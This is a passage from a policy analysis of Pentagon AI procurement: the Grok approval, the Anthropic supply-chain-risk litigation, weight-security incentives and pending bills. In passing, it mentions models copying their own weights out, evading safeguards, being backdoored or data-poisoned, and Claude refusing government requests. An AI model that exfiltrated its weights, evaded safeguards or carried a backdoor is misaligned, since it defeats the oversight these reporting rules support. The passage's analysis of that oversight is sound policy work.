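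Warren sent Hegseth ten questions on 15 March. She asked to see the agreement. She also asked whether the department had made xAI address the concerns of the NSA, GSA and the former responsible-AI chief, and whether it had tested Grok the way it normally tests what it buys. She wrote that it was unclear what documentation xAI had provided about its safeguards, or whether the department had evaluated that documentation before approving the model. None of the questions is about how xAI protects its model weights.

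The Pentagon doesn't appear to have answered publicly. Warren (2026) wrote again on 6 July, still asking what testing the Pentagon does. By then SpaceX had absorbed xAI and was one of the eight companies with classified agreements.

Grok reached GenAI.mil on 31 August, more than eight months after officials had said it would soon follow Google's Gemini there. According to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, Grok and ChatGPT had both cleared Impact Level 5, the department's top security category for sensitive unclassified data. An unnamed official said the department was "moving at wartime speed". (Anews had reported in February that Grok was already available on unclassified military systems, so some staff may have had it by another route.)

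The delay shows that even a model Hegseth himself had promised could still be held up. It is unclear whether the cause was a security check, a contract negotiation or ordinary engineering trouble. The delay isn't strictly a failure to meet the 30-day target, which concerns updates to the latest models.

### Who softened and who didn't

In the Grok case, the assessors mostly don't seem to have softened their findings. The NSA reportedly raised problems, and so did the responsible-AI chief, who worked in the office responsible for spreading AI through the department. This suggests that an agency's wish for a product doesn't reliably produce favorable assessments.

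The NSA's review is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because the reviewers may have been under no pressure to approve Grok. The review came before the Pentagon's 2025 contract with xAI and before Hegseth's targets. GSA's findings are stronger evidence, because its staff kept testing and objecting after their leaders had allegedly rushed them and the White House had asked for Grok back.

These findings were also leaked, and while people leak harsh assessments that officials ignore, they have little reason to leak mild ones. If other assessors had been too lenient with Grok, or with another company's model, outsiders probably wouldn't know. The case shows that a department in a hurry can still produce honest findings, but not how often that happens.

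The pressure to deploy quickly may have influenced the decision to approve Grok. Officials with authority over it could have knowingly accepted the risks, thought xAI had fixed the problems, or thought the assessors were wrong. Only the first would be an override in the ordinary sense. Wiles reportedly accepted an explanation of why the concerns didn't apply to the government's version, which is different from knowingly accepting a risk. The Pentagon's reasons aren't public. If an official had written down which of the NSA's concerns remained and why the military should use Grok anyway, Congress could at least dispute the decision.

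Pressure on approvals can also affect later findings. The responsible-AI chief who wrote the memos left. If people who object are more likely to leave, an office's reports will become milder over the years even if no one edits the drafts. One departure doesn't establish such a trend, and the other departures from CDAO had many causes, including a government-wide effort to cut staff.

The concerns reported in any detail were about how Grok behaves and how open it is to manipulation, not about the theft of its weights. Futurism reported that multiple officials considered Grok more susceptible than other systems to "data poisoning", in which false or manipulated data corrupts what a model learns from. This concern comes closest to weight security, since poisoned training data can change the weights. But an attacker can poison a model without access to its weights, so a model that is easy to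 poison may still be very hard to steal. The NSA's classified review may also have covered xAI's own defenses, but without its details, we can't tell from the Grok case whether the Pentagon would ignore a warning about stolen weights.

The models have changed as well. GSA was listing Grok 3 and Grok 4 in August 2025, and the NSA's 2024 review presumably covered an older version. A newer version might be better or worse at resisting manipulation. It would be a mistake for officials to reject Grok forever because of an old review, or to dismiss the review because a new version had come out. The sensible response is to test the new version, and Warren wanted to know about such testing.

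### Other reasons to want Grok

Speed may not have been the main reason for approving Grok. In February 2026 the Pentagon was demanding that its suppliers allow "all lawful" uses of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and Google and OpenAI were still negotiating. To get a second model quickly, the Pentagon could have pursued Google, OpenAI or xAI, but xAI was the first of the three to accept its terms for classified work. Hegseth's January memo had asked for both fast deployment and an "any lawful use" clause, so the two motives are hard to separate.

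Michael said the Pentagon needed several models because the leading one changes every month, or even every week. This is a decent argument for adding a supplier, and it also makes the hurry easier to understand. The department had only one model on its classified networks and was about to drop it. That dependence was part of the reason for the deadline, because each week without a replacement was damaging.

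J.B. Branch argued in *The Trump Administration's Grok Dilemma* (2026) that the administration put speed, political alignment and closeness to vendors ahead of managing risk. Branch works for Public Citizen, an advocacy group that had campaigned to keep Grok out of the government, so he isn't neutral. Political favor would explain why the White House reportedly asked GSA for Grok specifically, which a general deadline doesn't explain. It explains less about the other companies, several of which got onto classified networks in 2026 without Musk's connections.

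Branch also describes what may be the clearest example of an agency using a tool before it had finished assessing it. The Energy Department was piloting Grok at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, where staff used it to answer questions, summarize material and draft documents. The department's own inventory of AI tools listed both the pre-deployment testing and the impact assessment as "in-progress". Unlike most of the Grok story, this doesn't rest on unnamed sources.

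A small pilot can be a reasonable way to test a tool, and the inventory doesn't record any finding that the department ignored. The danger, as with GCC High, is that the review drags on while more people start using the product. A pilot at Livermore would be easy to stop after a month. But if hundreds of people rely on the product before the tests are finished, the agency will already have decided to keep it when the findings arrive.

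## When a dispute with a vendor becomes a security finding

An agency that depends on a vendor, or is in a hurry to use its product, has a reason to assess it leniently. If the two get into a dispute, the agency may instead have a reason to call the vendor a security risk on weak evidence.

The main example is Anthropic, which the Pentagon designated a supply-chain risk under two separate laws in March 2026. Such a designation is a formal finding that restricts the use of a vendor's products in federal contracts on national security grounds. In August a federal court in California struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation, and in September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other.

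### Two limits on the use of Claude

American intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, the government version, in March 2025. Anthropic's usage policy for the military permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and couldn't see what the military asked the model.

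For a long time the limits didn't seem to concern any security officials. While they were in force, the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In June 2025 GSA and the Pentagon authorized Claude for the most sensitive unclassified work. The Pentagon didn't identify any supply-chain risk from Anthropic before 2 March 2026.

The dispute began in the fall of 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic were discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon insisted on a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not the ones on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, emailed Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law didn't account for the surveillance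 AI would make possible. He also offered several times to help the military move to another vendor.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and didn't mention any security problems with it. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense requires.

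Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a think tank, saw a contradiction in the Pentagon treating Anthropic as both vital to national defense and a danger to it, according to Reason's *Anthropic Labeled a Supply Chain Risk, Banned from Federal Government Contracts*. The threats are easier to reconcile if the Pentagon feared losing Claude. Ma (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* that defense leaders had been shocked to realize how indispensable Anthropic was and that they could lose access. Dependence on the vendor may therefore have made the department harsher.

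Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and about an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on social media. The Pentagon wrote its formal justification the following week.

### What the government had to find

The older of the two laws, Section 3252 of title 10, lets the Secretary of Defense keep a supplier out of the military's national security systems, such as those for intelligence, command and weapons. Congress defined a supply-chain risk in this law as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it, in order to spy on or disrupt it. The Secretary must first consult procurement officials. He must then determine in writing that excluding the supplier is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures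 aren't reasonably available, and explain this to Congress.

Section 4713 of title 41, enacted by the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, also requires the government to consider less intrusive measures, and it normally gives the supplier notice and a chance to respond. But its definition of supply chain risk refers to a "person" instead of an adversary, and its list of dangers ends with "otherwise manipulate" where the older law has "otherwise subvert". The Pentagon notified Anthropic that using its products in "covered procurements" presented such a risk, according to the notice as quoted in the company's petition to the appeals court (Anthropic, 2026).

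Amodei stressed in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the designation applied only when customers used Claude directly in Pentagon contracts. Hegseth had announced that anyone who did business with the military was barred from any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The government later conceded in the California case that no statute allowed this broader ban.

The only analysis behind the Section 3252 designation was a four-page memo by Michael, dated 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party". The risk rose, he wrote, when Anthropic insisted on its terms, and again when the company supposedly asked for a role in approving operations. He wrote that it then rose further because Anthropic was "increasingly hostile" in the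 press and had questioned the military's use of Claude in an operation.

Michael was badly placed to assess the risk. He had been negotiating the contract with Amodei since December, and he was responsible for spreading AI through the department. The Pentagon's regulations call for the under secretary for intelligence to do the risk assessment. Hegseth had also announced the decision three days before the date on Michael's memo, which was supposed to inform it.

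### Opposite rulings

Judge Rita Lin decided the California case on 27 August. The appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, ruled on 25 September in an opinion by Judge Gregory Katsas. The table's account of the majority's reasoning follows Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis openly critical of the ruling.

| Issue | California court, on Section 3252 | D.C. Circuit majority, on Section 4713 |
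|---|---|---|
| Must the supplier mean harm? | Yes, the law targets covert acts by an adversary | No, an ability to manipulate the product is enough |
| Can Anthropic alter Claude? | It can't touch a deployed copy, and the Pentagon tests each new model | It trains the model and could in theory supply updates |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because the contract talks had failed |
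| Was it lawful to give no warning? | No, nothing was urgent enough to justify it | Yes, the Iran war began within days |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

By the time of both rulings, the government had given up Michael's most alarming claim. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government didn't rebut, that a deployed model stays the same and that the company can't access, change or shut it down. To change Claude, Anthropic has to train and hand over a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it in operations.

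The government argued instead that AI models are hard to inspect, so Anthropic might hide something in a future version. Lin answered that many defense suppliers could try to slip something harmful into an update. She found that Anthropic differed only in having questioned the Pentagon and publicly explained its refusal.

The D.C. Circuit majority thought Anthropic's role in training and updating Claude was enough to support the Pentagon's conclusion. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority read the phrase "otherwise manipulate" to include simply operating or controlling the product, whatever the company's motive. The judges also pointed to occasions when Claude had refused government requests, although Anthropic had since fixed the problem. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal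 AI Procurement* quotes the opinion as finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion.

The courts disagreed partly because they were applying differently worded laws. A company that openly refuses to allow some uses of its product isn't obviously "subverting" anything, but it does have some control over the product. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer worries about how far this reasoning goes, and asks whether a cloud company would be a supply-chain risk if it threatened to cut off a government customer that hadn't paid its bill. The different wording can't explain why the courts disagreed about motive, however, since both were looking at the same few weeks of conduct.

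Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic fit the 2018 act's definition of a supply-chain risk. (The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* describes her as arguing that it "did". This is presumably a slip for "did not", since she was dissenting from a ruling against the company.)

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, either before the same judges or before the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that covers practically every contractor. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request a week later. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* (Vincent, 2026) reports their argument that the panel's decision is binding nationwide because Congress gave the D.C. Circuit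 sole jurisdiction over such designations. They also called "conclusion first and justification later" the hallmark of pretext. The government opposed the rehearing on 18 November, when the petition was still pending, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026).

### A supply risk or a contract dispute

There is a serious case for the Pentagon's view. A commander needs to know in advance that a tool will work, and a vendor that objects to some lawful operations makes this less certain. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon in December 2025 it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of their limits. A military would understandably find that intolerable.

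Anthropic's views could also affect an operation without a phone call, because training shapes what a model refuses to do. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had not been using Claude Gov. Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Claims That Anthropic’s ‘Soul’ Creates a Supply-Chain Risk* quotes Michael objecting on CNBC in March to a "policy preference that is baked into the model". Whether the military can accept a particular limit also depends on its plans, which a vendor or a judge mostly can't see.

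Michael was still defending the designation on CNBC on 20 November. He said Anthropic was "definitely" a supply-chain risk because "they don't want to do the things that we need them to do", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, and that the Pentagon's supply chain consists largely of weapons developers.

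Michael described much broader limits than the two in the court record. He may have been thinking of Anthropic's general usage policy, which Reason reports has prohibited designing weapons since June 2024. He may also have meant the restrictions Anthropic had offered to drop, since the two sides never signed a new agreement. Either way, his explanation was about what Anthropic permits and didn't mention backdoors or sabotage.

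On the other reading, a customer and a supplier disagreed about terms, and the customer called the disagreement a security threat because it could. Anthropic's lawyer told the D.C. Circuit in May that the government can decline to buy Claude if it doesn't meet the government's needs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor. The government replied that choosing another vendor wouldn't keep Anthropic out as a subcontractor, which is a reasonable point, but Lin noted that Michael hadn't made it in the memo.

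The government also didn't behave as if it thought Anthropic was dangerous. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract to say "we are very close here". That email makes sense if the government objected only to Anthropic's terms, since a better contract would have solved the problem. But the government told the California court that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever the contract said, which would be a reason not to want a contract with the company.

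Other parts of the government kept working with Anthropic, including the NSA, which began using Mythos in the spring. The D.C. Circuit majority thought this work was too limited to matter. The Pentagon reaffirmed the designation on 3 June (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*). About two weeks later, Trump said he no longer saw the company as a national security threat (Constantin, 2026, *Trump says he no longer views Anthropic as a national security threat*). The Pentagon didn't change its position, and in October Michael ruled out Anthropic's return (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

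The Pentagon had decent grounds to stop buying Claude but much weaker grounds to call Anthropic hostile. Without the claim about backdoors, the remaining argument is that Anthropic trains Claude and could put something harmful into the next version. OpenAI, Google and xAI could do the same with their models, so this can't explain why only Anthropic was designated a supply-chain risk. Both courts traced the designation to the dispute, though Judge Lin attributed it to Anthropic's public criticism and the D.C. Circuit majority attributed it to the failed negotiations.

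One sign of bias is a finding that changes when the agency's relationship with the vendor changes but the vendor's security doesn't. The Pentagon went from seeing no supply-chain risk to seeing an unacceptable one within days of a public quarrel, and nobody claimed that Anthropic's technology had changed. The majority's account suggests an innocent explanation. The Pentagon's needs had changed since Hegseth's January memo, and by late February it knew that Anthropic wouldn't meet all of them. That could justify a new finding about the terms, but not the claim that a "hostile party" controlled the model.

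### No finding about the weights

Neither designation seems to have rested on how well Anthropic protects its model weights. Michael's memo was about what Anthropic itself might do to Claude, and so were the majority's reasons, as the law firm describes them. The fear of hidden changes comes closest to weight security, which includes protection against tampering, but the suspected tamperer was the developer. The Pentagon could have designated Anthropic for the same reasons even if no spy could have reached its weights, and it would not have designated a careless developer that accepted "all lawful uses" on those grounds.

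The Pentagon could arguably have used these laws to act on a vendor's weak security. If a foreign spy could get in and alter the weights before delivery, an adversary might sabotage the system. Michael told the court that the Pentagon was auditing the Anthropic technology it already had for malicious or unintended intrusions. The government never claimed that the audit had found any wrongdoing.

The case is therefore weak evidence about how agencies judge the security of model weights, but it shows how loosely a buying agency can use the word "security". If the Pentagon calls a vendor a risk, the reason may be a spy, a software flaw or a contract clause, and an outsider can't tell which without seeing the evidence. Dalton warned in Reason that the government will have less credibility the next time it designates a company a risk, even one with real ties to a foreign adversary.

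Outsiders can examine this finding only because Anthropic sued and the government had to produce its file. A vendor that gets a lenient assessment has no reason to sue, and a citizen who suspects leniency would probably have trouble getting a case heard. Courts are therefore much better able to catch an agency that is too harsh on a vendor than one that is too lenient.

### Telling the customer about weaknesses

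Assessors rely on vendors for much of their evidence, and vendors have less reason to be open if a customer might use what they disclose to exclude them.

The Anthropic case gives vendors some reason for caution. When Amodei said that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, he was telling a customer about a weakness in his product. The file the government used to defend the designation included an email from Anthropic saying that it had almost fixed the problem at the Centers for Disease Control. In November a think tank allied with Trump urged the full D.C. Circuit not to rehear the case and cited the company's own statements about the threats frontier AI poses (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*).

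Exclusion can also cost a vendor far more than its Pentagon contract is worth, because it affects other companies that work for the Pentagon. Anthropic estimated that the full set of restrictions would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company because they were worried about the government's actions.

Suppose a vendor discovers that too many of its engineers can copy the weights. To use invented numbers, it would lose 100 if the customer excluded it, and 150 if it hid the problem and was found out, because it would also be punished for hiding it. With a 20 percent chance of discovery, the expected loss from keeping quiet is 30. If the vendor thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the customer will exclude it for reporting the problem, the expected loss from reporting is only 10, so it reports. If it thinks the chance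 is 40 percent, that loss is 40, so it keeps quiet. Inspections could make it report after all by raising the chance of discovery to 30 percent, because the expected loss from keeping quiet would then be 45.

Some people close to the industry expect this sort of effect. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions could "chill open deliberation" about the technology. The former officials argued that companies can't commit to developing AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes might lead to a designation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer now advises businesses to route their contacts with the government about Anthropic, where possible, through employees who understand the legal risks. This is sensible for the businesses, but an assessor could end up hearing from a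 lawyer instead of the engineer who knows about the problem.

No public evidence shows that a vendor has hidden a weakness in its weight security because of the case. Anthropic stayed in frequent contact with several agencies about Mythos after the designation. But telling officials how powerful a model is carries less risk for a company than telling them how someone could steal it. The Pentagon also punished a public refusal, not a private report of a flaw, and a vendor that gets on well with the department may see little reason to worry. The effect is probably strongest for a company already in a dispute with its customer.

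## The case for letting the buyer assess

There is a decent case for letting the customer assess a vendor's security. The vendor may not want to show a customer its weaknesses, but any assessor would have to see them. If a spy gets into OpenAI, the Pentagon's operations may suffer, so the Pentagon has a reason to find the weaknesses first. It can refuse to buy until a company lets its inspectors in. Unlike most outsiders, it also has staff with security clearances who know how foreign intelligence services work.

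Banks used the first of these points in his October letter. According to IANS, he wrote that insider threats at AI companies were becoming "a direct risk to military operations" as the Pentagon relied more on those companies. He accepted that the leading companies have security programs, but he thought private industry couldn't deal with a threat of this size on its own, and he asked what extra money and staff the Pentagon would need. Banks therefore sees the Pentagon's reliance on these companies, which critics treat as a conflict of interest, as the reason it should get involved.

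### Who loses when a spy steals the weights

Banks worried that an insider could reveal how the military uses a model, plant a backdoor in it or steal its weights. The Pentagon would bear most of the harm from the first two. A backdoor in a model that plans operations, for example, could get soldiers killed. The Pentagon's interests are therefore close to the country's on these two dangers.

Theft of the weights is different, because most of the damage happens somewhere else.

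| Loss from stolen weights | Who mainly bears it | How much the Pentagon feels it as a customer |
|---|---|---|
| The developer loses its lead and part of the return on its training costs | The developer and its investors | Hardly at all |
| A competitor sells a model that cost it almost nothing to train | Rival developers | Hardly at all |
| A foreign military gets a frontier model | The United States and its allies | Not as a customer, though defending the country is its job |
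| An adversary studies the copy for ways to fool the military's version | US forces | Directly |
| Criminals use a copy with the safeguards trained out | Companies, hospitals and the public in many countries | As one target among many |
| Outsiders read what staff typed into the model | Usually nobody, since the weights don't normally contain it | Only if the developer trained the model on it |

A theft can therefore do enormous harm while leaving an agency's data and service unaffected. Gillibrand's earlier bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), deals with this sensibly. Its list of incidents includes any theft of model weights, whether or not the theft affects the Pentagon, and attempts by a model to copy its own weights out. It includes compromised software, hardware or cloud services only if the compromise could reasonably affect the model supplied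 to the department.

The Pentagon is an unusual customer because it would have to face a foreign military armed with the stolen model. The argument from shared interest is therefore much stronger for the Pentagon than for GSA, which mostly wants useful software for federal workers at a good price. But the Pentagon would face the same foreign military even if it had never bought the model, so this part of its interest comes from its mission rather than from being a customer. Other agencies with a security mission share that interest, including some that aren't waiting for the product.

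The department's interests can also differ from those of the officials who run it, who may bear very little of a loss even when the department bears all of it. An official who delays a popular model gets complaints right away, but a theft may never come to light, or may do so years later, when he may have another job.

An agency that would bear part of the loss from a theft may have enough reason to check a vendor's security, but not enough to check it thoroughly. In an example with invented numbers, a theft would cost the country 100. Reading the vendor's documents costs the agency 1 and lowers the chance of a theft by 3 percentage points. A full inspection, with interviews and site visits, costs 5 and lowers the chance by 10 points.

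| Loss the agency bears | What reading the documents saves it (cost 1) | What a full inspection saves it (cost 5) | What the agency does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 10 | Inspects |
| 40 | 1.2 | 4 | Reads the documents |
| 10 | 0.3 | 1 | Neither |

The agency in the middle row wants the weights to be safe and judges what it reads without bias, but it stops inspecting early because others get most of the benefit of going further. Congress could fix this by paying for the inspections, which is one good reason to take Banks's question about money and staff seriously. Money would help less if the agency were avoiding the inspection because it feared the result.

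### Access as a condition of sale

A researcher can visit a developer's data center only if the developer agrees, and a regulator usually needs a law, but a customer can put the visit in the contract. The Pentagon has shown that it can get terms it cares about. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight of in-use*, reported that eight companies signed agreements with it in May to deploy their technology on classified networks "for lawful operational use". The Pentagon could presumably have got a right to inspect how these companies guard their weights if it had pushed for that as hard as it pushed Anthropic on permitted uses.

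The threat of exclusion gives the Pentagon more leverage than its budget suggests. Its direct payments are tiny compared with what the leading developers earn, but Anthropic expected to lose billions of dollars from the restrictions, far more than its contract was worth. As with GCC High, that leverage shrinks once a product is in wide use, and the Pentagon has already deployed several models.

Contracts also give the government access only to companies that want to sell to it. Anthropic was left out in May, and its weights are as attractive to thieves as any other developer's. If the government relied only on the Pentagon's contracts, it would have the least access to a developer it was in a dispute with, although a theft from that developer would harm the public just as much.

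### What S. 5601 asks companies to report

The Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which Banks and Gillibrand introduced on 29 September, would write some of this access into law. According to The Vanguard USA (2026), which worked from the published text, the bill covers companies that meet two tests. A company must have, or be seeking, Pentagon contracts for AI worth at least $100 million in total. The company and its affiliates must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development in the three years before the contract, or the company must use a model from another company that did.

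The second test includes firms that build products on another developer's model. This is sensible, since Claude mostly reached classified users through Palantir. But such a firm may know little about how the developer guards its own copies of the weights, so it could honestly report everything it knows and still leave out the place a thief is most likely to try.

The Secretary of Defense would have 180 days after the bill became law to issue the regulations. Companies would then have to describe how they vet staff, limit insider threats, control access, secure their supply chains and protect their models from theft and tampering. They would have to say who has access to the weights and to training, according to Vincent. They would also report known or suspected incidents such as espionage or sabotage, and cases where a model evaded its safeguards or acted without being told to. They would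 have to submit all of this with any bid and certify at least every 90 days that it was still accurate and complete.

This is much more information than any agency is publicly known to get today. A Pentagon official could learn that 50 people at one company can copy the weights and 500 at another, and could ask the second company why. Because companies would repeat the exercise every quarter, the official would also see whether those numbers were going up.

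Urgent problems have shorter deadlines. A company would have 72 hours to report anything that presents an acute national security risk, such as a theft of weights, and seven days to report a material vulnerability or worrying behavior by a model. After a 72-hour report, the Secretary would have seven days to inform the Armed Services committees of both chambers, so Congress could hear of a theft within ten days of its discovery. A House proposal, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would have developers report dangerous incidents to the Commerce Department instead. According to PYMNTS, developers would have seven days to report, and Commerce would then have 48 hours to tell Congress about the most serious cases. Congress would learn of those in about nine days, so sending reports to the buyer gets the news to the Pentagon sooner but not to Congress any sooner.

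The deadlines all start when the company discovers something, so a reporting duty does nothing about a theft that nobody detects. A customer, rather than Microsoft, detected the 2023 intrusion.

### Checking the reports

Vincent describes the bill as requiring the Pentagon to "continuously vet" its suppliers, but most of the duties described in her article and The Vanguard USA's fall on the suppliers, which write and certify their own reports. Neither article mentions an inspector, an outside audit or a required minimum level of security. The Pentagon could add some of these in its regulations, depending on how much it wanted to know about its suppliers' security.

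Somebody would also have to read the reports. If all eight companies with classified agreements met the thresholds, the Pentagon would get at least 32 recertifications a year, besides the incident notices. FedRAMP's trouble with GCC High suggests how long even one incomplete report can take to review.

Neither account describes a penalty for a bad report. A company that knowingly certified something false could probably face a fraud claim under existing law. It's less clear what would happen to a company that truthfully reported weak security. Since the report goes in with the bid, contracting officials could count it against the company or buy anyway. Congress might not find out which they did, because the notice to the Armed Services committees is for acute risks. If 500 engineers can copy the weights, that is a standing weakness rather than an incident, and the Pentagon might be the only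 reader who ever knows about it.

S. 5601 would do a lot about missing evidence but not much about the assessor's stake in the result. Dismissing the bill for that reason would still be a mistake, because nobody in government has the evidence now, and written reports would give a later investigator something to compare with the Pentagon's conclusions.

The bill is with the Senate Armed Services Committee. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. It might also pass as part of a larger bill. Banks has also worked on bipartisan language in the annual defense authorization bill that would require AI contractors to report potential insider threats, according to Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*.

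### Security rules in the defense authorization acts

Congress's annual defense authorization act for 2026 already addresses the security of AI the Pentagon buys. LawAI's commentary lists physical and cybersecurity procurement requirements for AI systems among the act's notable provisions. An earlier Senate committee version called for a "comprehensive cybersecurity and physical security framework" for AI the department procures, according to Mondaq's *AI Implications in Senate and House Committees Versions of FY 2026 NDAA*.

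A framework like this could supply the standard that S. 5601 seems to lack. Officials could compare a company's report with a written requirement and record whether the company met it. For weight security, that would work only if the requirements covered the copies of the weights on the developer's own machines and the Pentagon put those requirements into contracts. The department would also be setting the standard for suppliers it wants to keep, so its stake in the product could influence how strict the standard is, even if every later finding were accurate.

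The bills for 2027 concentrate on incidents. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would create a program to report, track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the Pentagon. Incidents would include an AI system causing unintended harm, operating outside its approved guardrails or performing materially worse, according to Mondaq's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD*. These are failures of a system in use, and a spy who copied a developer's weights wouldn't cause any of them at the Pentagon. The program's separate category for exploitable weaknesses might cover the flaw the spy used.

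Under the House program, someone who reports a problem in good faith wouldn't face adverse contract action "on the basis of that report alone". Mondaq warns that contractors may find this less reassuring than they hoped, probably because the word "alone" leaves the Pentagon free to investigate after a report and act on what it finds. Forbidding that would be strange, since a company could then escape any consequence by confessing. But the clause might still reduce a vendor's fear of exclusion enough to make honesty the better choice.

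The same House bill would require the head of CDAO to set up a "Rapid Deployment Framework" covering the security, authorization and deployment of AI models. One official would be responsible both for deploying models quickly and for the process that decides whether they're secure enough. Sponsors of such a provision could argue that security staff work better when they join a project at the start. That's often true in software, but involving them early makes it more important that somebody else can see their findings.

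The AI provisions listed in the Senate Armed Services Committee's summary of its 2027 bill include a central repository for AI incidents and security standards for AI agents, but don't mention model weights. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), offered by Representative Jackson of Texas, comes closer. It would have the Pentagon advise AI contractors on vetting staff, controlling access and spotting unusual activity, though the advice would be explicitly voluntary.

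Many defense contractors already have to report cyber incidents within 72 hours under a long-standing contract clause, so the deadline in S. 5601 isn't new. The existing clause mainly covers incidents affecting protected defense information, the contractor's systems that hold it, or support that the Pentagon has designated as operationally critical. If a developer keeps no such information on its commercial training cluster, a theft of weights from that cluster might not trigger the clause. S. 5601 would cover such a theft because its reporting requirement depends on what happened to the model.

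None of the 2027 language was final in mid-November. Congress returned from the midterm elections with the two chambers' bills still to reconcile and a large disagreement over defense spending, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Defense Daily's *Kaine* reported that Senator Tim Kaine expected the authorization act and the spending bill to "get resolved at the same time". Democrats will control both chambers from January and have promised close oversight of the Pentagon's contracts. If the committees ask to see the evidence behind the findings, that oversight could matter more for biased assessments than any of these provisions.

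### What the NSA knows

The best argument for letting the Pentagon assess its suppliers is that part of the Pentagon, the NSA, knows things nobody else does. RAND's experts disagreed most about what would stop a top intelligence service. The NSA breaks into foreign networks and watches other countries try to break into American ones, so its staff can probably judge which defenses would work better than a private auditor can. American intelligence agencies may also know that a developer is being targeted, or that one of its employees has been meeting a foreign handler, and they can't publish that information.

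Congress has been trying to get some of this knowledge to developers. In June 2025 Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and several colleagues proposed that the NSA write an "AI security playbook", according to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Defend American AI Innovation* (2025). The Senate version called for procedures to protect model weights and ways to limit insider threats, PYMNTS reported. The 2026 defense act then gave the NSA a similar order, according to Legis1. A playbook lets the agency share what it knows with companies without assessing them.

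Gottheimer now wants the NSA to assess the models too. He and Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. Under the bill, a developer would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before releasing it, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The developer would also have to provide information about the model's training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days, which could be extended once by another 30, to determine whether the model could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. MeriTalk reports that the developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model.

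The bill would make the voluntary early access in Executive Order 14409 mandatory. Like that order's benchmarks, its review would measure what a model can do, not how well the developer protects it. The bill would also give part of the Defense Department a say over whether products the department wants can go on sale.

The NSA's stake could bias it for or against a release. Hegseth wants new models within 30 days of their public release, so an NSA recommendation that delayed a release would make his own department wait. If the Pentagon were in a dispute with the developer, officials might instead welcome the delay. The bill also lets a developer go ahead if the government doesn't finish the review in time. This protects companies from endless delay, but it also means that an agency under pressure to allow a release could miss the deadline instead of writing a lenient report.

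The Commerce Department would write the regulations in coordination with the Pentagon and the NSA, so a department outside the military would have some influence over how the reviews work. The bill is before the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the House Intelligence Committee.

### Gottheimer on private testers

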